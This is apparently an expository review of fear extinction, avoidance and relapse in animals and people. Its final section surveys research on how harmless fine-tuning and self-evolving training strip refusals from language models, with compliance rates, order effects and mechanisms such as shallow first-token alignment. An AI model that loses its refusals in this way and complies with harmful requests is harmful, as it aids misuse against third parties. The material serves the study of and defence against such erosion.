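Avoidance doesn't last in every actor-critic learner. The A3C agent that Saunders and colleagues trained on Pong is an actor-critic, and continued training kept undoing its avoidance. The actor-critic explanation works for the dog only if other learning doesn't change its preference for jumping.

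The theories probably describe different cases. The review *Measuring maladaptive avoidance* distinguishes two groups of animals. Some keep avoiding because they are still afraid, having had few chances to learn that the cue is harmless. Others keep avoiding even after extinction has reduced their fear, and the review suggests that their avoidance may have become a habit controlled by different brain circuits. Preventing the response should help the first group but might do little for the second.

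### Protection from extinction in people

Peter Lovibond and colleagues tested protection from extinction directly in 2009. Their participants learned that certain coloured cues led to an electric shock, and that pressing a button during one of these cues would cancel the shock. The researchers then repeatedly showed a different shock cue without shocks, and only one of two groups could press the button during these trials. When both groups then saw the cue with no button available, the people who had been able to press it expected a shock more strongly than the other group, and their skin conductance (a measure of sweating) rose more. They had apparently credited the button for the absence of shocks in the earlier trials.

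The experiments in *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans* tested whether people stop avoiding once their fear has been extinguished. Participants first learned to press a button that prevented a shock. When the researchers took the button away, or told participants that it no longer worked for them, expectations of danger and skin conductance both rose sharply. Both then gradually declined while the response was blocked and no shocks came. Up to this point, participants behaved as the Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts.

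But when the button became available again, people went back to pressing it. In the second experiment, the researchers then withdrew it again, and participants expected more danger again if their extinction period had been short, but not if it had been long. Telling people they couldn't use the button seemed to reduce later avoidance more than physically removing it, though this compares results from two separate experiments.

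Pressing a button takes almost no effort, so a person who is fairly sure that the danger has gone may still sensibly press it. Persistence in this experiment is therefore weak evidence of a fault in learning. It does show that avoidance can outlast most of the fear that produced it, which measuring fear alone would not have revealed.

### When avoidance fades quickly

The dogs in the barrier experiments gave up little by jumping. López-Moraga, Luyten and Beckers (2024), in *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats*, studied rats that had to give up food to avoid a shock. The hungry rats pressed a lever for food, and a tone signaled a coming shock through the floor. They could avoid the shock by stepping onto a platform before it came, but they couldn't reach the lever from there.

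Each of these rats had a partner that heard the same tones and received the same shocks but had no platform. Any difference between the two would therefore come from being able to avoid shocks. Each group had about a dozen rats. After two days of training, the researchers turned off the shocks.

With the platform still in place, avoidance fell significantly after a single session. López-Moraga and colleagues counted a rat as persistent if it still spent more than half of the tone on the platform at the start of the third day, and no rat did. In a later experiment with only two days of extinction, two of 11 rats met a similar standard in follow-up tests. The rats that could avoid lost their fear about as fast as their partners, whether or not they had the platform during extinction. Any protection from extinction was too weak to detect with groups of this size.

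López-Moraga and colleagues suspect that the lost food explains the difference from older experiments. That fits the actor-critic account, in which avoidance fades sooner when the animal gives up more by avoiding. A rat that steps down early to get food also hears the tone while off the platform and learns that it is safe. But the task also differed from many older ones in that stepping onto the platform didn't turn off the warning tone. The rats had also trained for just two days. When other laboratories trained rats on the same task for ten days, about a quarter of them kept avoiding.

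Longer training can make avoidance much more persistent. In *Prolonged avoidance training exacerbates OCD-like behaviors in a rodent model*, rats practised the platform task for either 8 or 20 days. For the next four days they heard the tone without shocks, while a clear plastic barrier kept them off the platform. Both groups froze about equally at first, but the rats with 20 days of training lost much less of their fear and kept avoiding afterwards. Avoidance evidently doesn't always fade just because animals have to give something up for it.

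More practice doesn't always have this effect. In *The Role of Fear-Withdrawal and Relaxation-Approach in Avoidance Responding*, Bagne (1974) trained animals to run from a shock area to a safe one until they reached a low, medium or higher standard of performance. Once the shocks stopped, animals trained to the medium standard kept avoiding longest, and those trained to higher standards stopped sooner. Bagne attributed this decline to the animals having begun to relax in the shock area too. Their extra successful trials may have taught them that the shock area was safe, while the extra days on the platform task mainly strengthened the habit or the fear.

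How long an animal keeps avoiding therefore depends on how much it loses by avoiding and how much it still experiences of the situation that is now harmless. The famous dogs are an extreme case, because the shock was very strong and an easy response took them away from the warning almost at once. An animal that has to go hungry to stay safe may stop avoiding within days.

### Fear across a lifetime and across generations

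If an animal never meets the cue again, its fear can't be extinguished, so any loss must come from decay or interference. Charles and colleagues saw no such loss over 27 days, and Greg Gale and colleagues tested a much longer interval in 2004. They paired a tone with a shock ten times in young adult rats. Sixteen months later, most of a laboratory rat's adult life, they trained the same rats with a different tone in a different chamber. Control rats then froze at high and similar levels to both tones. Rats with damage to part of the amygdala, a brain region essential for learned fear, froze much less to both.

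Very little of the fear had decayed on its own, although both tones produced so much freezing that a small loss could have gone unnoticed. The rats had spent the sixteen months in cages where they had little to learn, so the experiment is better evidence against passive decay than against interference.

Wild prey seem to offer a natural version of this experiment. In 2001, Joel Berger, Jon Swenson and Inga-Lill Persson reported on moose in places where large predators were returning after an absence of 50 to 130 years. In Scandinavia, brown bears along the edge of their expanding range killed adult moose at unusually high rates, apparently because the moose had lost their wariness of bears.

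Moose rarely live beyond about twenty years, however, so the animals that the bears killed had been born long after the predators disappeared and had no experience of them to forget. Earlier generations' experience had been lost, and calves could no longer learn from mothers that knew the danger. Krypotos and colleagues note that people, too, can learn avoidance by watching someone else's fear or by being told of a danger. Such learning matters where a first encounter could be fatal, but it stops when no one left in the group knows of the danger.

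The moose also relearned quickly. In the Yellowstone region, mothers that had lost calves to returning wolves became far more sensitive to howling, and Berger and his colleagues concluded that prey could adjust within a single generation. The moose killed at the front of the bears' return had never learned to avoid bears, so they resemble a new model trained on data without accidents. An agent that learns to keep away from a cliff and later walks off it is more like a moose that survived a bear attack when young and then lost its caution after years without bears. The Scandinavian killings provide no evidence that this happens.

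## Why extinguished fear comes back

Extinction often reduces an animal's fear only temporarily. Psychologists know of four main ways to bring the fear back, three of which don't require pairing the cue with the shock again. Most researchers have concluded that extinction leaves much of the original learning in place.

### Four ways that fear returns

An extinguished response can return after time has passed, which is called spontaneous recovery. Ivan Pavlov described it in dogs that he had trained to salivate at the sound of a metronome by giving them meat powder after it. He then ran the metronome without food until they stopped salivating. After a break of minutes to hours, the metronome made them salivate again. As Anselme and Güntürkün (2026) recount in *Connecting extinction learning in the laboratory and the wild*, Pavlov concluded that the dogs had not simply forgotten, since the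 response came back without further training.

Quirk (2002), in *Memory for Extinction of Conditioned Fear Is Long-lasting*, measured how quickly extinguished fear returns in rats. He gave them seven pairings of a tone with a shock, then 20 tones without one. Separate groups waited in their home cages for 0 to 14 days before hearing the tone again. Rats that waited longer froze more, and by day 10 freezing was back to 100% of its original level. But when the tones continued without shocks, the rats' fear extinguished more quickly than it had the first time, which showed that they still had some memory of the extinction training.

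The effect of time is less regular in people. *The impact of distal stress on the spontaneous recovery* tested 112 participants either one day or two weeks after extinction. Fear ratings, expectations of a shock and startle responses recovered, but skin conductance did not. Recovery was no stronger after two weeks than after one day. *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning* describes an experiment in which fear recovered much more a week after extinction than on the same day. The two results are compatible if most recovery in people happens within the first day or so.

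Renewal, the return of fear outside the context where it was extinguished, needs no delay. Researchers label renewal experiments with three letters, which stand for the contexts of conditioning, extinction and testing, in that order. In an ABA experiment, a rat learns to fear a tone in chamber A, undergoes extinction in chamber B and then hears the tone again in A. In an ABC experiment, the test takes place in a third chamber. In an AAB experiment, conditioning and extinction both take place in A and the test in B.

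In *A Neurally Constrained Computational Model of Context-Dependent Fear Extinction Recall and Relapse*, Rajagopal and Polk (2024) compared a model with classic results from Mark Bouton's animal experiments. In those experiments, fear returned almost completely in the ABA design, somewhat less in the ABC design, and substantially but incompletely in the AAB design. It hardly returned when the animals were tested where extinction had taken place. In the ABC and AAB designs, the animals had never received a shock in the test chamber, so they could not simply have been afraid of the chamber.

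To produce reinstatement, the experimenter gives the animal the shock by itself and later plays the tone. In Kennedy, Lee and colleagues' *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain* (2024), two half-second shocks revealed differences between groups of rats that had seemed equally unafraid at the end of extinction. Anselme and Güntürkün note that reinstatement is strongest where the animal first learned the response and mostly absent elsewhere. It also occurs with rewards, as when rats that had stopped pressing a lever for cocaine started again after a single injection.

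In rapid reacquisition, the experimenter pairs the tone with the shock again, and the animal relearns its fear faster than it first learned it. *Behavioral and immunohistochemical characterization of rapid reconditioning following extinction of contextual fear* (Williams, Kim and Lattal, 2019) lists this among the four commonly studied ways to unmask an extinguished response. An animal would be expected to relearn somewhat faster if even a little of the original association had survived, so it matters how much faster it relearns. In the Rescorla-Wagner example from the previous section, ten tones without shock left the tone with a strength of 0.11. A rat starting at that strength needs seven pairings to get above 0.8, while a rat that has never heard the tone needs eight. If extinction were unlearning, it would therefore be hard to explain a saving of much more than one pairing.

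Milad and Quirk (2011) regard the four effects together as strong evidence that extinction adds a new association rather than erasing the old one. But the return of some fear shows only that some of the original learning survived. Quirk's rats are better evidence than most because their freezing returned in full without further shocks.

### A second memory that depends on context

Bouton argues that a tone has two meanings after extinction. The animal has one memory in which the tone predicts a shock and another in which it predicts nothing, and the context determines which one it retrieves. It retrieves the shock memory more or less anywhere, but the other mainly in the circumstances where it learned it.

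This explains renewal. A rat that leaves the extinction chamber loses the surroundings that help it retrieve the second memory, so it falls back on the first. It makes little difference whether the rat moves to the original chamber or an unfamiliar one. Bouton explained spontaneous recovery the same way, by treating time as part of the context. Two weeks later, the chamber may look the same, but the rat is no longer in the period when extinction took place. A new shock restores part of the original situation, which accounts for reinstatement and contributes to rapid reacquisition.

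Anselme and Güntürkün describe one theory of why the second memory depends more on context. In this theory, an animal pays little attention to its surroundings while the tone reliably predicts the shock. When the shock fails to come, the animal looks for a reason and learns about its surroundings as well. An experiment with pigeons supports this. The birds learned about several cues, and renewal occurred only for those whose extinction began at about the same time as a change of context. Apparently an animal ties its new learning to the context only if the context could plausibly explain why the cue's meaning changed.

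Some researchers think time has a simpler effect, and the second memory just fades faster than the first. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* simulates spontaneous recovery as a decay of inhibition. In Rajagopal and Polk's model, the association between tone and shock is permanent, whereas associations with a context decay. Extinction works only through the context, so its effect disappears and fear fully returns over 21 simulated days. This is close to the curve that Quirk found. But Quirk's rats lost their fear faster the second time, which shouldn't have happened if their memory of extinction had simply faded.

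Rajagopal and Polk's main new prediction also lacks support so far. It concerns counterconditioning, in which the experimenter pairs the tone with a reward after fear conditioning. In their model, this creates a lasting association between tone and reward, so less than half as much fear should return after three weeks as after ordinary extinction. However, the systematic review describes an experiment in people in which counterconditioning made no difference to how much fear returned after a week.

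Brain research also suggests that the animal stores extinction separately from the original fear. Lebron and colleagues (2004) report that rats with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, lose their fear normally during an extinction session but don't remember the extinction the next day. In healthy rats, neurons in part of this region start responding to the tone the day after extinction, and the stronger their response, the less the rat freezes. Rajagopal and Polk cite more recent evidence that extinction memories form among neurons in the amygdala that also respond to rewards, rather than those that respond to shocks. The absence of an expected shock may therefore work as a kind of reward.

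### Inferring that the situation has changed

Bouton's account doesn't explain what counts as a context or when an animal forms a new memory instead of revising an old one. *The computational nature of memory modification* (Gershman, Monfils and colleagues, 2017) proposes an answer to both questions based on latent causes, which are hidden situations that the animal infers to explain which events go together. *Explaining the effectiveness of fear extinction through latent-cause inference* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2022) calls the two causes in an extinction experiment "dangerous" and "safe". The animal learns a separate association between tone and shock for each cause, and on every trial it estimates which cause is active.

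The estimate follows Bayes' rule. For a trial without a shock,

new odds = old odds × P(no shock | old cause) / P(no shock | new cause),

where the odds compare the old, dangerous cause with a new one. Suppose a rat enters extinction with odds of 10 to 1 in favour of the old cause, because it has no reason yet to think that anything has changed. Under the old cause, the chance of no shock is 0.1. Under a new cause, about which the rat knows nothing, it is 0.5. Each shockless trial then multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2.

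| Trials without shock | Odds, old cause to new | Probability of the old cause |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 0.4 to 1 | 29% |
| 3 | 0.08 to 1 | 7% |

After one trial the rat still thinks it is probably in the old situation, but by the third it has almost given up that idea and assigns the trials to a new cause. The rat corrects each association in proportion to the probability that its cause is active. Once the probability of the old cause has fallen to 7%, the rat learns about the new cause from further tones without shocks, and the old association stays almost unchanged.

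The example simplifies the theory by holding the 0.1 fixed. In the full model, the first few trials weaken the old association slightly, which makes the next missing shock less surprising and slows the change of belief. A small prediction error changes the old association only a little because there is little to correct, and so does a very large one, because the animal decides that the situation is new. Gershman and colleagues therefore expect the old association to change most when the error is intermediate.

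A new shock is strong evidence for the dangerous cause, which explains reinstatement. Suppose the odds in favor of the dangerous cause are 0.08 to 1, and the rat has learned to expect a shock 90% of the time under the dangerous cause and 5% under the safe one. A single shock multiplies the odds by 18, to 1.44 to 1, so the dangerous cause is again more likely.

Gershman and colleagues explain spontaneous recovery by assuming that causes tend to persist, so a trial counts as evidence for its own cause in proportion to 1 divided by the time since it happened. If a rat has one conditioning trial on day 0 and one extinction trial on day 1, their weights on day 2 are 1/2 and 1, which gives the dangerous cause a probability of 33% before the rat has heard anything. On day 31 the weights are 1/31 and 1/30, and the probability is 49%, because the extinction trial has lost nearly all the advantage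 of being more recent.

In this example the probability of the dangerous cause can approach 50% but never pass it, so recovery should always be incomplete. Quirk's experiment had seven conditioning trials and 20 extinction trials, so by the same calculation the probability would level off at about 7/27, or 26%. Recovery should therefore have been especially incomplete, but all the freezing came back. Gershman and colleagues acknowledge that a few experiments have found seemingly complete recovery, and that their theory would need another mechanism to explain it.

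The theory better explains why the timing of extinction matters. Song and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats began extinction 10 minutes, an hour, 24 hours or 72 hours after conditioning. Fear returned strongly in the rats that waited a day or more. It hardly returned in those that began within an hour, in tests of spontaneous recovery, renewal or reinstatement. If events close together in time seem to have the same cause, the rats that started early would have revised their original memory instead of forming a second one. So extinction can probably weaken the original learning, but the usual procedure happens to prevent this by leaving a night between conditioning and extinction.

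An ordinary neural network has no comparable step, but it can still learn to respond differently in different contexts. Anselme and Güntürkün describe a simulated animal, controlled by a deep neural network, that showed ABA renewal without being programmed to do so or given an explicit signal that the context had changed. The renewal occurred only if training included the replay of stored experiences.

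### Withdrawing the shocks gradually

If an abrupt change leads the animal to infer a new cause, a gradual one might not. Gershman and other colleagues tested this in 2013, and Song and colleagues describe the design in detail. Rats received three pairings of a tone with a shock, and a day later they heard the tone 24 times. One group received no shocks that day. The gradual group received shocks with tones 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15, so the shocks became less frequent. A third group received shocks with tones 1, 6, 10, 13 and 15, so they became more frequent before they stopped. No group received shocks with the last nine tones.

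Thirty days later, fear had returned in the first and third groups but had barely changed in the gradual group. A reinstatement test showed the same pattern. The results after one day had been misleading, because the gradual group was then more afraid than the group that had received ordinary extinction.

The theory that had inspired the experiment could not explain its result. In the original latent-cause model, each cause had a fixed probability of shock, which the animal estimated from the proportion of trials with shocks. The gradual and reversed groups had the same number of shocks, so the model predicted that they would learn the same thing. Song and colleagues added several assumptions to the model. For example, their simulated rats give more weight to recent trials, and between sessions they settle on the most likely explanation and discard the rest. The revised model ranks the three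 procedures correctly, but it still predicts less fear than the rats showed. Since Song and colleagues chose the assumptions to fit these results, the fit is weak evidence for the theory.

Kennedy and colleagues provide a more independent test, in which they made the shocks weaker instead of rarer. They first paired a tone with a 0.8-milliamp shock four times. Over the next three days, the gradual group heard eight tones a day with shocks of 0.4, then 0.2, then 0.1 milliamps, while the ordinary group heard the same number of tones without shocks. Both groups then had further days of tones alone. Two or three weeks later, the researchers tested the rats for spontaneous recovery, and in most of the experiments they tested for reinstatement the next day. Each group had about eight rats.

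| Experiment | Further comparison | Spontaneous recovery after gradual extinction | Reinstatement after gradual extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Lower | Not tested |
| 2 | A single extinction session | No clear difference | Lower |
| 3 | Same shocks in mixed order | No clear difference | Lower |
| 4 | Weakest shock from the start | Lower | No clear difference |

The result for spontaneous recovery is mixed. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that too little fear recovered in the second and third experiments for a difference to show. When they pooled all six experiments, with 46 rats in the gradual group and 47 in the ordinary group, the gradual group clearly showed less recovery. The result for reinstatement is somewhat firmer, since the gradual group showed less of it in two of the three experiments in the table that tested it. In the third experiment, the gradual group froze less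 than the other two groups by about 1.3 standard deviations, although with so few rats the true difference could plausibly be from 0.5 to 2.4. In a report published with the paper, one reviewer called the evidence "compelling, if somewhat inconsistent".

The comparison groups help rule out simpler explanations. Rats that got the same weak shocks in a mixed order had as much reinstatement as rats that got ordinary extinction, so the order must matter. Rats that went straight from the strong shock to the weakest had as much spontaneous recovery as the ordinary group, so the benefit did not come merely from learning that the shock had become mild. The study still lacks a direct measure of surprise. Another reviewer asked for evidence that a weaker shock produces a smaller prediction error than no shock at all, and Kennedy and colleagues replied that the usual test would not work with their design.

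But in their last two experiments, rats showed more spontaneous recovery than after ordinary extinction when the gradual reduction took place in a different chamber from the conditioning or began three weeks after it. Presumably the change of place or the delay made the situation seem new, and the rats then learned that the tone predicted shocks there too. The latent-cause model that Kennedy and colleagues were testing predicted neither result, because in that model only surprises about the shock can lead the animal to infer a new cause. In other versions, including that of Gershman and colleagues, any surprise can do so.

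However, an older study by Robert Rescorla found that gradual extinction protected rats less well against reinstatement than ordinary extinction did. Song and colleagues suggest that his 0.5-milliamp reminder shocks were too weak for the rats to find unpleasant. But Kennedy and colleagues used reminder shocks of the same strength and still found an advantage for gradual extinction, so the results probably differ for some other reason.

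### Changing the original memory

Some researchers instead try to change the original memory by interfering with it just after the animal recalls it. They think recall makes a memory temporarily unstable, so the brain must store it again, a process called reconsolidation. In 2000, Karim Nader and colleagues played rats a tone they had learned to fear, then injected the amygdala with a drug that blocks protein production. The rats were later much less afraid of the tone. The same injection had no such effect if the rats had not just heard the tone.

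Similar experiments support the idea of two memories. In medaka, a small fish, a drug of this kind reduced fear when given after a single reminder. When given after many reminders, it had the opposite effect, and a good deal of fear was back the next day. Gershman and colleagues propose that the drug weakens whichever memory is dominant at the time, which is the fear memory after one reminder and the extinction memory after many. It is less certain that such drugs erase anything. In one experiment with rats, fear was lower after one day but had recovered after six.

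Marie Monfils, Daniela Schiller and their colleagues later reported that the drug was unnecessary. A day after conditioning, they presented the cue once as a reminder, waited between 10 minutes and an hour, and then carried out ordinary extinction. Fear did not return in tests of spontaneous recovery, renewal or reinstatement, and in people the effect was still present a year later. If the wait was six hours, the reminder made no difference. This is puzzling because the reminder is itself an extinction trial, so the procedure differs from ordinary extinction only in the pause after the first trial.

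Gershman and colleagues explain the effect without assuming that the memory becomes unstable. In their model, the animal keeps thinking about the reminder during the pause and lowers its estimate of how often the old cause produces shocks. The missing shock then fits the old cause better, so the animal lowers the estimate further. By the time extinction begins, the animal attributes the trials to the old cause rather than a new one, and the trials therefore weaken the original association. If the pause is much longer, the elapsed time leads the animal to assign the trials to a new cause. The theory predicts that distracting the animal during the pause would abolish the effect.

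Other laboratories have had mixed success with the procedure. Gershman and colleagues list several successful replications in rodents and people, and four failures. *Learned together, extinguished apart* reports another success, in which 12 rats given a reminder before extinction showed no significant recovery of fear 24 days later, while 10 rats given ordinary extinction did. But in 2020 Anastasia Chalkia and colleagues published a preregistered repeat of the original experiment in people and found no lasting reduction in fear.

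Supporters have offered reasons for the failures. One unsuccessful experiment used memories that were 29 days old instead of one day old, and another used boxes in different rooms. Either difference could have made the reminder seem unrelated to the conditioning. Gershman and colleagues concede that the second experiment did not systematically vary how similar the boxes were. *Memory destabilization is critical for the success of the reactivation–extinction procedure* proposes that the reminder works only if it makes the memory unstable, and that it didn't do so in every laboratory. This may be true, but it is of limited use unless researchers can detect this instability without waiting to see whether the fear returns.

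Even if the effect is real, it may not come from rewriting the original memory. *Dissociable memory modulation mechanisms facilitate fear amnesia at different timescales* reports that the procedure also reduces fear in the short term, and attributes the short-term and long-term effects to different mechanisms. For now, gradual extinction is the better supported of the two methods, although researchers have tested it far less often.

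### Why relapse may be useful

Anselme and Güntürkün cite estimates that 19% to 62% of patients who at first benefit from exposure therapy later relapse when they meet the thing they feared. But they argue that relapse is a sensible strategy outside the laboratory and that natural selection has favoured it.

A bumblebee that has emptied a flower stops visiting it, but the flower refills with nectar, so returning later is worthwhile. Many animals return to exhausted feeding sites, and hummingbirds and bumblebees time their visits to match how fast the nectar returns. Returning to a site after a delay resembles spontaneous recovery, trying elsewhere resembles renewal, and searching again after finding one item of food resembles reinstatement. An animal that erased what it knew about a site whenever the food ran out would have to rediscover the site each time. The same behaviour looks like a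 failure to learn in a laboratory chamber because the food there never comes back.

The argument may apply even more strongly to fear. Predators come and go much as nectar does. Anselme and Güntürkün say less about fear, but they mention guppies that retreated to deeper water when an artificial bird flew over and returned to the surface to feed once it had gone. A guppy that took one quiet spell as proof of permanent safety would eventually be eaten, while one that hid unnecessarily would lose only a little food. An animal should therefore keep its memory of the danger and act on it quickly when circumstances change.

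Explanations of this kind are easy to devise after the fact, and behaviour in a chamber can resemble behaviour in the wild without having the same origin. But Anselme and Güntürkün offer a way to test theirs. If they are right, animals that live on renewable food, such as nectar, should show strong spontaneous recovery and renewal. Desert rodents that search for wind-scattered seeds should show less of both, because they have less reason to return to the same place.

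## How later training weakens safety behaviour in language models

Training that contains no harmful requests can still remove much of a language model's tendency to refuse them. This loss is not extinction, because the cue, a harmful request, never appears in the training.

### Teaching and measuring refusal

Developers usually teach language models refusal in two steps. They first fine-tune the model on examples that pair a harmful request with a refusal, which makes each token (a word or part of a word) of the refusal more likely. They then have the model write its own answers, score these according to human preferences, and train it to produce more answers like those that score well.

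The resulting refusals tend to be formulaic. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

Researchers measure harmful compliance using different sets of requests and different judging models, and some judges count only the most harmful answers. A 30% rate in one paper is therefore not equivalent to 30% in another, but a rise within one paper is informative.

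### What harmless training does

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) first reported the problem in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two models on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. After one pass through the data, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with 31.8% of harmful requests, up from 5.5%, and Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 16.1%, up from 0.3%. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened safety more. Requests about malware and fraud were among those most affected.

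Newer models can lose their refusals after very little training. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models on 100 Alpaca examples, and harmful compliance rose from 6.2% to 75.4% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 7.3% to 63.6% in Qwen2.5-7B. Extra safety training beforehand gave limited protection. In a version of Llama already trained on about 10,000 additional refusal examples, harmful compliance still rose from 0% to 59.6%.

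These figures come from fairly aggressive training, however, in which Guo and colleagues updated every weight in the model and went through the examples five times. Llama's score on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge fell from 69% to 55%, so the training damaged more than refusal. Guo and colleagues also tried LoRA, a very common method that uses less computing power. It freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. With LoRA, harmful compliance was only 2.4% after 100 examples, lower than at the start, but it reached 44.8% after 5,000.

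Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also used LoRA, with 5,000 examples for each of their three tasks. Harmful compliance rose by an average of about 17 points in Mistral-7B and 28 in Llama-3-8B, as described earlier, but the final rates varied widely with task order. They ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% in Llama and from 57.9% to 76.2% in Mistral.

The effect of order is clearest for science questions. Llama's rate after this task was 10.4% when it came first and averaged 47.7% when it came last. That comparison exaggerates the difference because the second figure includes the effects of the two earlier tasks. The table therefore gives the change during each task, calculated from Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's results and averaged over the orders that put the task in that position.

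| Task | Change when first (points) | Change when second (points) | Change when last (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | +24.6 | +6.7 | −8.4 |
| Summarising German texts | +22.9 | +5.9 | +2.5 |
| Answering science questions | +4.6 | +7.2 | +17.3 |

Training on the same 5,000 coding examples raised Llama's compliance with harmful requests by 25 points at one position in the training order and lowered it by 8 points at another. A developer therefore can't tell whether a dataset is safe without knowing what the model was trained on before it.

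A model that has just trained on code might answer harmful requests too clumsily for the judge to count the answers as harmful, so the fall after coding may not be a recovery of caution. Qi and colleagues suggested something similar in 2023 to explain why extra passes through Alpaca didn't always raise harmful compliance further. Each figure in the table is based on only one or two sequences of tasks, but a repeat on Mistral with a different random seed gives the broad pattern some support. Mistral again ended highest when science questions came last and lowest when code did.

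Models can lose safety behaviour even without switching between tasks. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained models on three batches of code in a row, with a third as much data in total, harmful compliance still rose by 17.5 points in Mistral and 22.9 in Llama.

### A general loss of caution

The models also became less likely to refuse harmless requests that look alarming. On a difficult set of such requests, over-refusal fell from 13% to 4% in Mistral, from 72% to 12% in Llama, and from 79% to 61% in Gemma-2-9B, though Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured Gemma's rate in only one of the six task orders. On a second set that the models already seldom refused, over-refusal fell slightly in Mistral and Llama and rose slightly in Gemma.

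A developer who checked only how often the models refused harmless requests would have thought that fine-tuning had improved them. The two main models differ in whether they became worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or just more willing to answer everything. In the three task orders with suitable data, Llama's refusals fell from 97% to 64% on a sample of harmful requests and from 72% to 11% on requests that sounded alarming but were harmless. The gap between the two widened from 25 points to 53, which suggests that Llama could still tell them apart but had a higher threshold for refusing. Mistral's refusals fell from 72% to 15% on the harmful requests and from 13% to 4% on the harmless ones, so it had nearly stopped refusing anything. The harmful sample had only 60 requests, but these changes are too large to be due to chance.

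### Why refusals weaken

Most explanations begin with interference. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025), for example, treats the loss of refusal as ordinary catastrophic forgetting, with refusal as the first task and the user's data as the second. This doesn't explain why learning to write code should affect refusal at all. If refusal depends on *d* of the *n* directions in which the weights can move, a random update has on average a fraction *d/n* of its squared length in those directions. For 1,000 directions out of 8 billion, that is about one part in 8 million.

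Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, accept that an update for an unrelated task may at first miss the sensitive directions almost completely. They argue that it doesn't keep missing them, because the gradient changes as the weights move, and the curvature of the new task's loss bends the path towards refusal. In simplified form, the displacement *x* in a sensitive direction starts with no speed but a constant acceleration γ, so after training time *t*

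x = ½γt².

The damage to refusal grows with the square of the displacement, as ½λx², where λ measures how sensitive refusal is in that direction. Together these give

damage = ⅛λγ²t⁴.

Doubling the length of later training would do 16 times as much damage to safety behaviour. This result holds only early in training and under idealised assumptions, but it would explain why a model's refusals can seem stable and then weaken quickly.

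In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked how the weights of Qwen3-8B changed during fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples. They defined a "danger" direction by fine-tuning a copy of the model on harmful answers and subtracting the original weights from the copy's. The weights moved in this direction throughout the harmless training. The model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 while most of that movement took place, then dropped below 1 even though the movement had slowed.

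The late collapse fits Springer and colleagues' theory, but the early movement fits it less well, because in the theory the weights first move in harmless directions. The two groups defined their directions differently, so the results may be compatible. The drift may also have a simpler explanation. A copy of the model trained on harmful answers learns to be harmful, but it also learns to answer whatever it is asked, and training on any set of requests with answers would push the weights toward answering whatever is asked. This would fit the decline in over-refusal.

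Other researchers propose that harmless examples weaken safety behaviour when they change a model's weights in similar ways to harmful ones. Guo and colleagues tested this by ranking Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients matched those of harmful examples, then training on the 100 that matched least. Choosing dissimilar examples reduced the loss of safety behaviour but didn't prevent it. Harmful compliance in Llama still reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% after training on 100 random examples. A different ranking method helped less, and in the version with 10,000 extra refusals it slightly increased harmful compliance.

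Later training may also weaken safety behaviour because safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. When Qi and colleagues (2025) made the original Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, start every answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", harmful compliance fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. A model can therefore score well on safety tests after learning only how to open its answers.

Neither step of the usual training teaches a model to stop partway through a harmful answer. In the first step, people don't write example answers that start explaining how to make a bomb and then refuse. In the second, a model that always opens with a refusal never gets partway into a harmful answer, so it never receives a low score for continuing one. Similarly, the agent on the hill got no practice near the edge because it kept well away from it. Once later training makes the opening refusal less likely,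 little else stops the model from giving a harmful answer.

To test the idea, Qi and colleagues penalised changes to the first five tokens of responses while they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise conversations. Afterwards the model complied with 3.2% of harmful requests, compared with 23.4% without the penalty. This is good evidence that the first few tokens matter for safety in that model. They also trained the model to refuse partway through a response that had begun harmfully, and later harmless fine-tuning then weakened its safety somewhat less. How far into a response safety training has an effect also depends on the method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes training in stages that suppressed harmful text between the 20th and 100th tokens nearly three times as strongly as a standard method. This doesn't by itself show that refusal would survive later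 training.

Guo and colleagues locate the damage in the network's final layer, where they think the model turns its recognition of a harmful request into a refusal. After harmless fine-tuning, a measure of how sensitive refusals are to small weight changes rose elevenfold in that layer, while the same measure for science questions hardly changed. But they calculated the refusal measure from the gradients that would make a refusal more likely, and such gradients tend to grow when refusals become unlikely, so the rise could be a result of the lost refusals rather than their cause.

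These explanations largely overlap. If refusal depends mainly on the first few words of a response, training that makes answering more likely will easily remove it.

### Agents that learn from their own successes

Some language-model agents continue to learn after their developers finish training them. They practise tasks, keep what works, and either update their own weights or save written lessons to consult later. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested several kinds of these agents and found that they became less safe as they improved.

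When later training changes a model's weights, the loss of safety behaviour looks much like the interference described above. A model that sets and solves its own coding problems became gradually less safe over 200 steps of training. An agent that operates a computer at first refused harmful instructions and avoided clicking on phishing websites, but it stopped doing both after training on tasks chosen to address its earlier failures. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) reports a similar decline in three families of models, whose refusal rates fell from 96–99% to about 70–75% over 500 steps.

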